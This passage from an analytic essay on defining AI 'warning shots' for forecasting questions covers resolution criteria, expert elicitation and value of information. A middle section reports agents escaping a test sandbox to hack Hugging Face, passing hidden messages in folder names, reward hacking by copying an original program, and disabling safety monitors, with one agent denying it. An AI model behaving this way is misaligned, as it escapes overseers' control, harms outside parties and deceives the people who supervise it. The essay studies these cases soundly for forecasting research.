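A response can also show that an event was serious. ZA50, another question from *Conditional Trees*, asks whether developers will try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $5 million after it seeks power in some way. Even opening a bank account would count as seeking power. Outsiders can see that a company gave up an expensive product, even if they never learn what the system was trying to do. FRI tested how much the superforecasters' ratings depended on who had answered, and the ratings for ZA50 depended on this less than those for CX50.

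But ZA50 resolves no if the developers notice the same behaviour and leave the system running. A forecaster might well find that more frightening.

### Reasons to leave it out

Including the response changes not-C as well as C. If CX50 resolves no, there may have been no disaster, or AI may have killed a million people and governments may have reacted well. A forecaster has to give one P(U | not-C) for both. In the example with 100 disasters, suppose that 35 of the 900 futures without a disaster also end in extinction, which makes the overall probability 5%. The forecaster's answers then depend on which disasters count:

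| What counts as the warning shot | P(C) | P(U \| C) | P(U \| not-C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster with a response that works | 6% | **5%** | 5% |
| Any disaster | 10% | **15%** | 3.9% |
| Disaster with a response that fails | 4% | **30%** | 4% |

With the first definition, a warning shot seems to make no difference, because in this example the bad news about AI from the disaster happens to cancel out the good news about people from their response. With the last definition, a warning shot multiplies the risk by six. Someone who saw only one of these rows could easily mistake the forecaster for an optimist or a pessimist.

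A combined condition is also less useful to the people who have to respond. A government preparing for an AI disaster needs to know how much a good response would help. It can't learn this from a forecast that assumes the response fails, because the forecaster never estimates what would happen if the response worked.

Responses are also harder to judge than disasters. Investigators can count deaths, but a panel that assesses a response has to compare the actual risk with what it would have been if nobody had responded. Panel members may have spent years campaigning for or against stricter rules. If people worried about AI tend to find every response inadequate, the verdict could depend on who is on the panel.

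### Asking in two stages

The question writer can avoid most of these problems by asking about the disaster first and the response second. The forecaster's 1,000 futures then divide like this:

- **Disaster:** 100 futures
  - **Response works:** 60 futures, 3 of which end in extinction (5%)
  - **Response fails:** 40 futures, 12 of which end in extinction (30%)
- **No disaster:** 900 futures, 35 of which end in extinction (3.9%)

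She gives a 10% chance of a disaster, a 60% chance that the response works if there is one, and a probability of extinction for each of the three endings. Anyone can combine these to get her answer for a disaster with any response:

P(U | disaster) = 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%

A second forecaster might agree that the risk of extinction after a disaster is 5% if the response works and 30% if it doesn't, but give the response only a 20% chance of working. His probability of extinction after a disaster is then 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30%, or 25%. In a one-stage question, the gap between 15% and 25% would look like a disagreement about AI, although the forecasters disagree only about whether the political response would work.

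A third forecaster might think that the response makes no difference, and put extinction at 15% whether it works or fails. She gives the same one-stage answer as the first forecaster, but they disagree about whether a better response would help, which matters a great deal to anyone planning one. On the first forecaster's figures, raising the chance of a good response from 60% to 80% would lower the risk after a disaster from 15% to 10%, while on hers it would stay at 15%. The lower figure assumes that the response itself reduces the risk, but good responses might just be more common after disasters that were easier to deal with.

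FRI used something close to a second stage when it put CX50 on Manifold. The public question is whether the policy response will be insufficient if AI kills more than a million people before 2050. A complete tree would also need a matching question on whether the deaths will happen, but FRI's list of public questions doesn't include one. If the deaths don't happen, nobody will find out who was right about the response.

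Each extra stage also means more work for forecasters. When FRI asked superforecasters about every combination of four questions, they faced 16 scenarios and had to make the probabilities add up to 100%. This was so laborious that FRI didn't ask the experts to do it. Asking about a disaster and a response produces only three possible outcomes, since there is nothing to respond to without a disaster.

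The two-stage form doesn't define a good response. "Insufficient" is no easier to judge in the second question than in the first, so the second question should be about an action that a resolver can check. MD40's criteria would work with a deadline tied to the disaster. The question could be whether, within two years of the disaster, the US and China both belong to an organisation that sets AI standards and verifies that members follow them. Forecasters who expect such an organisation to be useless will give nearly the same probability of extinction with it as without it, and the question writer can then look for an action that those forecasters think would matter.

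## Would the AI incidents of 2026 count?

Several AI incidents in 2026 were of the kind that forecasters had been trying to describe in advance. Agents built by OpenAI broke into another company's servers, Anthropic found that its own models had breached three organisations, and in October two more OpenAI agents weakened the software that monitored them. OpenAI called the break-in a warning shot, but it falls far below the usual thresholds for deaths and damage. Whether it satisfies FRI's questions about power-seeking and deception depends on how one interprets a few words in each.

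### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents in an isolated environment, and OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards so that the test would show their full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got onto the internet on 8 July, against the rules of the test, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

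In its technical report, OpenAI describes the harm by listing what the agents reached. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also attacked one other outside service and later gained administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI's customers lost no data.

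The agents were trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Most of the agents already had the right answer, but some had read online that the test also checked how they had found it, so they kept searching Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the break-in didn't improve the agents' scores. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, counted about 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 that joined the attack. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked METR and another group, Redwood Research, to look only at 7 to 13 July. The first message board, however, dated from May.

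OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An alert on 27 June led its staff to the message board, but the people on call advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary. Another alert on 19 July led to the investigation that connected the agents to Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped the test runs still in progress, quarantined the research model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and delayed training runs for its most advanced models.

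### Later disclosures

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, its first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026).

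The October incidents happened during ordinary coding work inside OpenAI. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app. On 3 October it took this as permission to switch off alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the human programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI said it was still investigating whether the models were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. According to IANS's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026), nobody outside the company was affected, and OpenAI promised more reviews and stricter safety requirements.

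### The wording of the two questions

The expert behind ZA50, the power-seeking question, had suggested conflicts with an AI system that make its developers shut it down. In the version that McCaslin and colleagues wrote, the answer is yes if, by 2050, developers attempt to "disable or destroy" an AI system of their own that cost at least $5 million to develop. They can do so voluntarily or because a regulator makes them. The system must first have done at least one of these things "autonomously":

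- requisitioned a large amount of computing power
- opened or taken control of a bank account or crypto wallet
- tried to manipulate people into acting on its behalf
- infiltrated the control system of infrastructure or a factory
- acquired, seized control of or interfered with weapons
- tried to spread copies of itself, or to get around its developers' or users' efforts to restrain it
- engaged in hacking or cyberattacks

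Of the 23 questions that superforecasters rated, ZA50 ranked fourth for how much they expected to learn from it. In the 2023 project, Rosenberg and colleagues used the same list under the name "Power-seeking shutdown", but raised the minimum cost to $10 million and gave no deadline. Most of that project's questions ran to 2030, so participants may have assumed that this one did too. The higher minimum makes no difference to the 2026 incidents. FRI's reference point is AlphaGo Zero, a game-playing program from 2017 that cost an estimated $35 million to train. OpenAI's research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

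ZD30, the deception question, is titled "Deceptive behavior warning shot". Its expert imagined a newly deployed system doing something bad or deceptive, and a fault analysis finding that it wasn't a mistake. In the finished question, any one of three things is enough by 2030:

- **An inquiry:** A system from one of the top three AI laboratories does something its designers didn't intend. The company, a government or an independent regulator investigates, and reports that the system acted, or may have acted, deceptively towards its developers or deployers. Concealment can count, and the deception "may be passive".
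- **Damage:** A system from one of those laboratories does something unintended that causes at least $10,000 of damage in 2022 dollars, and a panel of experts concludes that it was hiding its plan from human observers or deceiving them about it.
- **A laboratory's own report:** A top laboratory publicly reports that a state-of-the-art system it created engaged in "deceptive" behaviour, "intentional misrepresentation" of its goals or intentions, or something equivalent.

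The finished question doesn't require the system to be in use, and it omits the second half of the expert's idea, that the behaviour wasn't a mistake.

### Did OpenAI try to disable the model?

OpenAI responded to the July attack by stopping the agents' test runs and delaying the training of future models. ZA50 is about a system that cost millions to develop, which must mean the model and not one run of it. Otherwise the question could resolve yes whenever an engineer stopped a misbehaving test. The training delays did not change the model that had attacked Hugging Face.

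The quarantine is the only one of these steps with a good claim to count. Disabling a model doesn't require destroying it, so a company that locks away the weights so that nobody can run the model has arguably disabled it, even if the company could restore it later. But a quarantine might also mean that a small team keeps running the model behind stronger barriers to study it. In that case, a resolver who takes "disable" to mean a lasting end to the model's use would answer no.

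Shelving a model before release is weaker still, because the company's own staff may go on using it every day. In this case, OpenAI had never planned to release the research model, so there was no release to cancel. The only information outsiders had about what happened to the model was OpenAI's use of the word "quarantining".

The question also requires the developers to disable the system after it seeks power, but it doesn't say that the power-seeking must be the reason. GPT-5.6 Sol agents took part in the July attack and copied private test data from Hugging Face. OpenAI will presumably retire that model some day, and on a literal reading an ordinary retirement in 2028 could resolve ZA50 as yes. FRI clearly meant something else. In a summary of the question, McCaslin and colleagues wrote that developers "must attempt" to disable the system, which suggests that its behaviour left them no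 choice.

Two forecasters with the same expectations about AI can give different conditional forecasts if only one of them thinks the quarantine satisfies C. Suppose the one who doesn't count it considers 1,000 possible futures. Developers disable a power-seeking system in 300 of them, and 30 of those end in catastrophe, as do 20 of the other 700. Her P(U) is 5% and her P(U | C) is 10%. For the forecaster who counts the quarantine, C is already true in all 1,000 futures, so his P(U | C) equals his P(U), 5%. He can't give a P(U | not-C), because he has no futures in which C is false.

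### Was the hacking autonomous?

OpenAI had told the models to hack. ABC News reported that their task was to pursue "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". But the models apparently chose to target Hugging Face on their own.

If "autonomously" means that no human controls each step, the agents were already hacking autonomously when they attacked their practice targets, and every company that tests whether its agents can hack would have met this part of ZA50. If it means that nobody asked for the behaviour, attacking the practice targets doesn't count but attacking Hugging Face does, even if the agents did it only to finish their assigned task.

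The evidence also favours calling the attack autonomous in this narrower sense. OpenAI says that no human directed the agents, and one agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". Even if the resolver set the hacking aside, the agents also got around the controls that kept them off the internet, which fits ZA50's clause about circumventing developers' attempts to curtail a system.

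Anthropic's breaches are harder to classify, because the evaluations were misconfigured. If an error in the set-up pointed a model at a real company instead of a practice target, the model was following its instructions. If the model went looking for other targets once the error had given it a way out, it behaved more like OpenAI's agents. Knowing how many organisations were breached isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

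Some people would also question whether any of this was power-seeking. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's own account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but was mapping out what it could do and was fairly cautious. OpenAI likewise said the models were only trying to solve the test. This makes no difference under ZA50, because the question lists behaviours and sets no condition on motives.

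OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and started collecting access, credentials and other things that might be useful to the group. This is closer to the power-seeking that people worry about and resembles instrumental convergence, though it was on a small scale and aimed at a test score.

### Does a laboratory's own report settle ZD30?

The Astra agent that removed its monitor and denied it seems to satisfy ZD30's inquiry condition. OpenAI is surely one of the top three laboratories, it hadn't intended the agent to remove the monitor, and it investigated and published what it found. The condition covers systems that "may have acted" deceptively, so the resolver doesn't have to rule out the possibility that the agent's denial was a mistake, made because it had lost track of what it had copied and left out.

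The answer is yes as long as OpenAI can't explain what its agents did, because they "may have" been deceptive. Under the expert's original idea, the same uncertainty would suggest the answer is no, because a company without a satisfying explanation hasn't ruled out a mistake.

The agent that switched off the alerts is a weaker case. It hid information from the security team, which counts even though the concealment was passive. But it may simply have read its instruction about messages too broadly.

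It is also unclear whether the July attack involved deception. The agents passed messages to one another in folder names, which OpenAI's leaders failed to notice, but OpenAI calls this unauthorised communication and doesn't say that the agents were hiding from anyone. Its investigation also found that an agent assigned to recreate a piece of software had located the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. A teacher would call that deceptive in a student. Investigating 41 servers must have cost far more than $10,000, which would meet the damage condition, but a panel would still have to conclude that the agents were hiding their plan.

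A resolver may not need any of these incidents to resolve ZD30 as yes. FRI published the question in August 2024. A month later, OpenAI reported in its *o1 System Card* (2024) that a monitor had flagged just under 1% of the answers of its new model, o1-preview, as deceptive. OpenAI was a top laboratory, the model was state of the art, and the question uses the word "deceptive". That is probably enough, although the answers were found in an analysis of the model's behaviour and hurt nobody. Anyone forecasting ZD30 in 2026 is therefore conditioning on something that has probably already happened.

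The condition about laboratories' own reports also favors companies that don't look for deception or don't publish what they find, because only a published finding can satisfy it. OpenAI's new disclosure framework makes such reports more likely even if its models behave as they did before.

A stricter question from the 2023 project, "Power-seeking", avoids part of this problem. It requires a large, state-of-the-art model to show by 2030 that it is capable of "sustained deception of human experts". Zoe, the concerned group's median participant on this question, and Blake, the skeptics' median, each gave it a 10% chance. A yes would have lowered Zoe's forecast of catastrophe from 21% to 18% and raised Blake's from 0.20% to 0.22%. The Astra agent's denial hardly counts as sustained deception, because it was a single false statement, which OpenAI disclosed two weeks later.

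### The incidents against the definitions

The table treats each incident separately and leaves out the earlier report on o1-preview. "Deaths or damage" stands for FRI's "Warning shot" and escalating questions, JL50, HS40, PV50 and the Metaculus questions, which all require at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. CX30 is the question about administrative disempowerment.

| Incident | ZA50 and its 2023 version | ZD30 | Deaths or damage | CX30 |
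|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Disputed: is a quarantine an attempt to "disable"? | Disputed: was the cheating "passive" deception? | No: far too little harm | No: nobody lost access to money, votes, travel, the internet, housing or work |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Disputed: did the models act "autonomously"? | Only if an inquiry finds possible deception | No: far too little harm | No: same reason |
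| Alerts switched off, 3 October | No: OpenAI announced reviews, not a shutdown | Disputed: concealment or a misread instruction? | No: no outside harm | No: same reason |
| Monitor removed and denied, 6 October | No: OpenAI announced reviews, not a shutdown | Yes: it "may have acted" deceptively | No: no outside harm | No: same reason |

The July attack doesn't meet the deaths-or-damage definitions only because it was too small. It would easily pass FRI's 2023 rule for deciding when AI causes an event, since no human directed it and it was very unlikely to have happened without recent AI.

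The incident of 6 October counts under ZD30 but not under ZA50, although both questions are supposed to detect AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. The answer under ZA50 depends on what the developers did next. If OpenAI had withdrawn Astra after the denial, the case for a yes in the last row would be much stronger, even though the agent would have done the same thing.

### What the forecasting platforms show

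FRI posted ZA50, titled *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, on Metaculus and Manifold in August 2024. On Metaculus, 12 forecasters put the chance at 70% in October 2024. The probability on Manifold was 66% in May 2025. Both forecasts predate the attack on Hugging Face, so neither shows how forecasters would judge the quarantine.

The title on both sites ends "due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior", so someone who goes by the title will expect that developers actually shut a system down because of what it did. Under Manifold's full criteria, an attempt at any time afterwards is enough. Manifold's version adds that "credible sources" must report the event. This helps a little, since OpenAI's published account would probably qualify, but "disable" is still undefined.

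Another Manifold question about similar behaviour, *Will an AI system be known to have resisted shutdown*, asked whether this would happen in the real world before the end of 2024. Its author resolved it to no on 1 January 2025, having promised to use their "best judgement" and to consider, among other things, how widely the relevant people accepted that an incident had happened. This is less precise than a list of seven behaviours, but traders at least knew who would decide.

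FRI's questions are also the basis for a conditional market on Manifold, *will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* In May 2026, its prices implied a 45% chance of that outcome by 2100 if developers shut down an AI system for seeking power, and 13% if they didn't. The gap is weak evidence that such a shutdown would signal greater risk, because only two people had traded and the market's prices are inconsistent with one another.

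The overall probability must lie between the two conditional ones, so this pair implies that it is at least 13%. The market's prices in a second pair were 13% if revenue from deep learning, the method behind current AI, doubled every two years until 2030, and 5% if it didn't, so the overall probability can be at most 13%. Both pairs can be right only if the overall probability is about 13%, which would mean that the chance of a shutdown for power-seeking is close to zero. A year earlier, Manifold's separate market on that shutdown had put its chance at 66%.

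### Which definitions match common use

OpenAI called the July attack a warning shot "for us and for the world". It meant the attack was evidence that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can get around technical controls, work together through unapproved channels and "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Nate Soares, who wants companies to stop making such systems smarter, had used the same term a month earlier. OpenAI and Soares disagree about what should happen next, but both applied the term to an event that killed nobody and mostly harmed two AI companies.

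The experts who played down the July attack explained it as trial and error, and Carreira thought the agent meant no harm. They were disputing what the agents' behaviour revealed, not whether the attack was large enough. Carlsmith's use of "warning shot" also depends on what AI behaviour reveals, and two of his examples, escape from a contained environment and unauthorised access to resources, were part of the attack.

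Hubinger's definition requires a deployed model to do obvious real-world harm. The attack fits only partly, because it did real harm but mostly through a research model that had not been deployed when it broke into someone else's computers.

The definitions based on deaths and damage are therefore much narrower than what people meant by "warning shot" in 2026. They describe disasters, and a forecaster who wants to know how the world would respond to 10,000 deaths should keep using them but call the event a disaster. CX30 describes a different kind of harm, which a bank's faulty software could satisfy but the attack on Hugging Face doesn't. ZD30 is too broad, since a few flagged answers from a chatbot would probably satisfy it.

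ZA50's list of behaviours comes closest to common use, at least if "autonomously" means that nobody asked for them. The list covers the escape and the hacking without requiring anyone to die. But ZA50 also requires that developers then try to disable the system, which fits common use badly. OpenAI and Soares would presumably have called the attack a warning shot even if OpenAI had left the research model running.

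## How can a definition be written and tested before it is used?

ZA50's list of behaviours is close to what people mean by a warning shot, but its clause about disabling the system keeps the definition from matching that meaning. A question writer can catch such faults before anyone forecasts by drafting several versions and testing each against awkward cases.

McCaslin and colleagues gave their question writers a template for turning each expert's idea into a question. The writer considered different versions of the question and compared them by how much of the idea they kept, which events they would wrongly include or exclude, how easily somebody could judge the answer, and how much a forecaster would have to keep in mind. The colleague who had interviewed the expert had the final say on the wording. FRI didn't ask the experts to draft detailed criteria, which it considered a poor use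 of interview time and not what they were best at.

### A specimen condition

The condition below is only an example. It covers autonomous failure, so misuse would need a separate condition. The target outcome is that AI reduces the human population below 5,000 before 2100.

| Clause | Wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Disaster caused by an AI system acting outside its instructions | Some forecasters go by the title |
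| Dates | The event begins on or after 1 January 2027 and reaches the harm floor by 31 December 2031. | Not-C needs a date on which it becomes true |
| Harm floor | Within a year of the first harm, economic damage plus $10 million for each death comes to at least $10 billion in 2026 dollars. Damage includes repairs, replacement and lost business, but not stolen money or falls in asset prices. | Deaths and damage add up, and slow harm counts |
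| Ceiling and interval | The human population stays at 5,000 or more for at least 12 months after the event reaches the floor. | The catastrophe can't be its own warning, and people have time to act |
| Capability | The system runs on a general-purpose AI model and can take many steps without a person approving each one. | Leaves out autopilots and simple trading programs |
| Attribution | The system took a kind of action that its developer, deployer and user hadn't asked for and would have forbidden if asked beforehand. Without that action, the harm would not have happened when and as it did. The panel subtracts any harm that a person intended. | Separates disobedience from misuse and from ordinary mistakes |
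| Evidence | For deaths and damage, the panel takes the median of the estimates published within a year of the event. | Nobody can pick a convenient estimate |
| Resolver | The question names seven panellists and three substitutes in advance. None of them works for an AI developer or for the survey's funder. | Forecasters know who will decide |
| Voting | The answer is yes if at least five panellists think it more likely than not that one event met every clause. Without such a vote by 31 December 2033, the answer is no. | One or two doubters can't block a verdict |

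The capability clause describes a type of system instead of setting a test score, because a test that separates strong models from weak ones today may be too easy to do so by 2031.

The five-of-seven voting rule is easier to satisfy than FRI's 80% rule. If each panellist independently had a 90% chance of voting yes, at least five of the seven would vote yes 97% of the time, while a panel of five would meet FRI's rule 59% of the time. The five-of-seven rule still gives some protection against a mistaken yes. If each panellist had a 30% chance of voting yes, five or more would vote yes about 3% of the time.

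The question should also include rulings on cases that people are likely to argue about:

- **An agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company's servers, as in July 2026.** No, because the harm is too small.
- **A chatbot helps a terrorist make a pathogen.** No, because he intended the deaths.
- **Criminals hijack a water company's agent and poison the supply.** No, for the same reason.
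- **An extortionist tells an agent to shut down one hospital's computers, and it attacks 400 hospitals, killing 11,000 people.** Yes, because the deaths he didn't intend exceed the floor.
- **An AI coding tool writes a faulty update that crashes millions of computers.** No, because writing the update was its task.
- **An agent on an office task shuts down a power grid five minutes before a criminal gang would have done so.** Yes, if the blackout does enough harm. The gang's plan doesn't excuse the agent.
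- **Hundreds of copies of a model each do a little damage.** The panel adds up the harm if the copies worked together, but not if they failed separately.
- **The developer keeps the system running afterwards.** This makes no difference.

Even with these rulings, the specimen definition includes some events that a forecaster would learn little about extinction from, such as an agent doing $10 billion of damage by deleting a cloud company's backups to save money. It also excludes some that she would learn a lot from, such as an AI system killing 200 people in a failed attempt to seize a weapons laboratory. A threshold low enough to include the second event would also include many more like the first.

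The attribution clause is the most likely to cause trouble. After a disaster, any company will say that it would have forbidden whatever its system did, and panellists may disagree about what makes an action a different "kind" from those the company allowed.

### Do experts classify the same cases alike?

The question writer can test a clause like this by giving experts short descriptions of hypothetical events and asking whether each would count. The experts should answer privately, and most of the cases should lie close to a boundary. Including pairs of cases that differ in a single fact helps, such as whether the agent's user had approved a similar action the week before.

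Fleiss' kappa measures how much several people agree beyond what we would expect by chance. Suppose five experts classify four cases. Five experts form ten pairs, so for each case we can count how many of the ten pairs agree.

| Case | Yes | No | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes over hospital servers to cut costs | 5 | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| Agent attacks 400 hospitals instead of one | 4 | 1 | 6 of 10 |
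| Criminals hijack a water company's agent | 1 | 4 | 6 of 10 |
| Trading program misreads a price feed | 0 | 5 | 10 of 10 |

Overall, 32 of the 40 pairs agree, or 80%. Half of the 20 answers are yes, so two people who answered at random in those proportions would agree 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% of the time. Kappa is the agreement above chance, divided by the most there could have been:

kappa = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

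A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa also depends on which cases are chosen. If two cases had received five yes votes each and the other two had received four, 80% of the pairs would still agree. But with 90% of the answers yes, chance would produce 82% agreement, so kappa would be slightly below zero. About half the cases should therefore be ones that the writer expects to count. The vote on each case is more useful than the overall score, since a three-to-two split shows which clause needs revision.

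Doctors have run this kind of test on rules for deciding whether a drug harmed a patient. Mouton, Mehta and colleagues compared two such rules on 48 hospital cases in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (2017). One rule, from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, gives deliberately loose guidance and leaves the doctor or pharmacist to judge the case as a whole. The other, developed in Liverpool, is a flowchart of ten questions. Despite its more detailed structure, the flowchart produced less agreement. Two raters reached the same verdict in 22 of the 48 cases with the flowchart (kappa 0.27) and in 34 with the looser rule (kappa 0.61).

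The flowchart's developers had reached 0.60 with it themselves. In Mouton and colleagues' study, much of the disagreement came from two questions that required judgement, including one about how likely it was that an underlying disease had caused the event. Pharmacists tended to answer these differently from clinicians. Raters also didn't know how to proceed when a patient had died or when two drugs might both be responsible.

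The study had only four raters, who were already used to judging cases as a whole, so it doesn't show that loose rules are better. It does show that a detailed rule can work well for the people who wrote it and badly for others. People who didn't write the definition should therefore classify the vignettes.

Colleagues who know the experts well aren't a safe substitute for them either. FRI asked five people who had worked closely with worried experts to pick the questions those experts would find most informative. McCaslin et al. report that the experts didn't find the chosen questions more informative than the others.

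The same caution applies to a language model, because its output can't show the question writer what the experts will imagine when they read the text. But a model could cheaply classify hundreds of vignettes and point out contradictory clauses. McCaslin and colleagues suggested in 2024 that language models could help write and filter questions, and Bosse and colleagues have since used them to write and resolve questions automatically.

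### What do they picture?

Experts can agree on every vignette and still forecast different things, because the condition may cover a mix of cases. The writer should ask each expert to describe the typical event in a sentence or two, divide 100% among a short list of kinds of event according to how likely each is, and give the chance of catastrophe after each.

With these numbers, the writer can work out how much of the experts' disagreement comes from the weights they gave each kind of event. Ana and Ben gave 8% and 30.5% for the same condition. If both use the average of their weights, which is 40% for accidents, 22.5% for misuse and 37.5% for systems that resist control, both get about 19%, so the whole gap came from the weights. A large remaining gap would have meant that they also disagreed about what the events would lead to.

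An expert's direct answer should also match the one calculated from their weights. If an expert puts 90% of the weight on accidents, with a 5% chance of catastrophe after each, but answers 35% for the condition as a whole, they were probably thinking of something much worse than an accident.

### Different wordings and repeated questions

Another test is to split the experts at random and give each half a different version of the definition. For example, one half could see the specimen with its rulings and the other half without them. If the half that saw the rulings gives a much lower P(C), the rulings have probably excluded events that people would otherwise have counted.

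Such a test is weak when the group is small. Suppose 22 experts are split into two halves, and their answers have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Even if the wording has no effect, the averages of the two halves will differ by 20 points or more about 6% of the time.

The test works better with vignettes, because each expert can use both versions of the warning-shot definition, classifying some vignettes under one and the rest under the other. Mouton and colleagues similarly compared two rules by randomly assigning half of their raters to each rule, with a new draw for every case. Four raters produced 48 comparisons for each rule without anyone judging the same case twice.

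The writer can also ask some of the experts the same questions again a few weeks later. If they classify the vignettes differently, the wording is probably unclear. If they classify them the same way but change their forecasts, they may have learned something or may never have had a settled view. The writer should ask for P(U) again as well, because a major AI incident between the two surveys could shift every forecast.

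A repeat test can't replace the vignettes, because people who agree with their own earlier answers may still disagree with one another. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, a team of two experts reviewed the records of 25 patients again after a year. The kappa for whether a drug had done any harm was 0.74 between the team's two reviews but 0.24 between different raters.

Experts should also have the same amount of time on both occasions. FRI first had superforecasters spend about a minute rating each of the 75 questions, then gave them around 20 minutes for each question that passed this filter. The quick ratings only weakly predicted the later ones.

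### What established protocols do

According to *Review of SEE guidelines*, guidelines for expert elicitation recommend clear, well-defined, neutrally worded questions about quantities that matter to the decision. "Warning shot" is arguably not neutral, because it implies that the event is a sign of something worse.

The IDEA protocol takes its name from four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts study the questions and give private estimates. They then see one another's anonymous answers, discuss their reasons and settle any differences over what the questions mean. Finally, they give second private estimates, which the organiser averages.

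In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) put 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef to 76 people, such as how many starfish a survey would find. The agencies that would collect the data had checked the questions for clarity, but the organisers found two to be ambiguous when the first answers varied widely. They clarified both before the second round. Of the 58 people who stayed for that round, 45 changed at least one answer.

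Hemming and colleagues concluded that the discussion helped remove ambiguity and improved the judgments. But the discussion also brought in new evidence and let people correct slips. One participant changed a prediction of 60 starfish per search to 0.6, and the true figure was 0.14. The study had no group that discussed the evidence but kept the unclear wording, so the effect of the clarification alone is unknown.

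The organisers could check the answers within months, which nobody can do for extinction by 2100. Even so, they couldn't score a question about stranded turtles, because the method of collecting and reporting the data changed during the study. A question about a disaster in 2031 needs a second data source in case the first one disappears.

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, is a set of guides and templates for expert workshops. Version 4 includes a template for the "extension method", in which experts judge one quantity conditional on another (O'Hagan, *SHELF*). The method suits a warning-shot question, where experts must agree on what C means before they can estimate P(U | C).

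In a SHELF workshop, the experts make individual judgments, discuss them, and then agree on what an impartial observer would conclude. IDEA also involves discussion but doesn't require agreement. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to rank emerging issues, sought a shared understanding of the terms but let participants give different scores. This approach suits research on AI risk better, because the researchers want to study the differences that remain between forecasters.

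### The cost of precision

Testing a definition takes time, and so does reading one as long as the specimen. McCaslin and colleagues found that experts who had been willing to give interviews were much less willing to rate the finished questions. They also suspect that complex, technical questions attract fewer people on public forecasting sites, but they haven't tested this.

A precise condition can also be too rare to teach anyone much. Value of information (VOI) measures this by combining how far each answer would move a forecaster with how likely she thinks that answer is. FRI measures the size of a move with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different one probability distribution is from another. If the probability of catastrophe moves from p to q, the divergence is

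D(q, p) = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. VOI is the average divergence over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not-C) × D(P(U | not-C), P(U))

A sceptic might give the catastrophe a probability of 0.1% and the warning shot 0.2%, and say she would raise the catastrophe to 1.3% if the warning shot happened. Her numbers are consistent, because the chance of both events is 0.2% × 1.3% = 0.0026%, far below 0.1%. If the warning shot doesn't happen, her probability of catastrophe falls only to 0.0976%.

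- A yes has a divergence of 0.0214 nats. Multiplied by its 0.2% chance, this adds 0.000043.
- A no has a divergence of about 0.0000003 nats, and adds almost nothing.

The VOI is therefore about 0.00004 nats. To judge whether this is a lot, FRI divides it by the most the forecaster could learn, which is what she would gain from being told whether the catastrophe happens:

Maximum = −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

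With p at 0.1%, the maximum is 0.0079 nats, so the question provides about 0.5% of that. A yes would multiply her estimate of the risk by 13, but she gives a yes only a 1 in 500 chance.

Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a much more informative question. A sceptic who starts at 1% gives a yes a 20% chance, and would move to 3.37% after a yes and 0.41% after a no. The same formula gives this question about 9.5% of the maximum. A yes only slightly more than triples the sceptic's estimate, but it is far more likely.

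This doesn't mean that broader is always better. Take the forecaster with 1,000 futures again, and suppose that her 20 futures with a system that resists control are split evenly between short delays in shutting it down and long struggles to do so. Her VOI depends on which futures count:

| Condition | P(C) | P(U \| C) | Share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any warning shot | 40% | 8% | 3.1% |
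| System resists control | 2% | 40% | 5.9% |
| Long struggle only | 1% | 60% | 5.9% |
| Long struggle that also meets details only one in ten would meet | 0.1% | 60% | 0.6% |

Narrowing the condition from any warning shot to a system that resists control nearly doubles what she expects to learn, because it removes hundreds of accidents that wouldn't have changed her mind. Adding the details in the last row, such as the country where the struggle takes place, reduces what she expects to learn by nine tenths, because they exclude events that would have alarmed her just as much as the ones that remain. A clause is worth adding if it removes events that would affect the forecast differently from the ones that remain, or if people couldn't agree on what counts without it.

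Forecasters would draw these lines in different places. For every question FRI's participants rated, at least one of them expected to learn little or nothing from the answer. A high VOI also means only that a forecaster expects to change her mind, and she could be wrong to do so.

### Three ways to keep a broad condition clear

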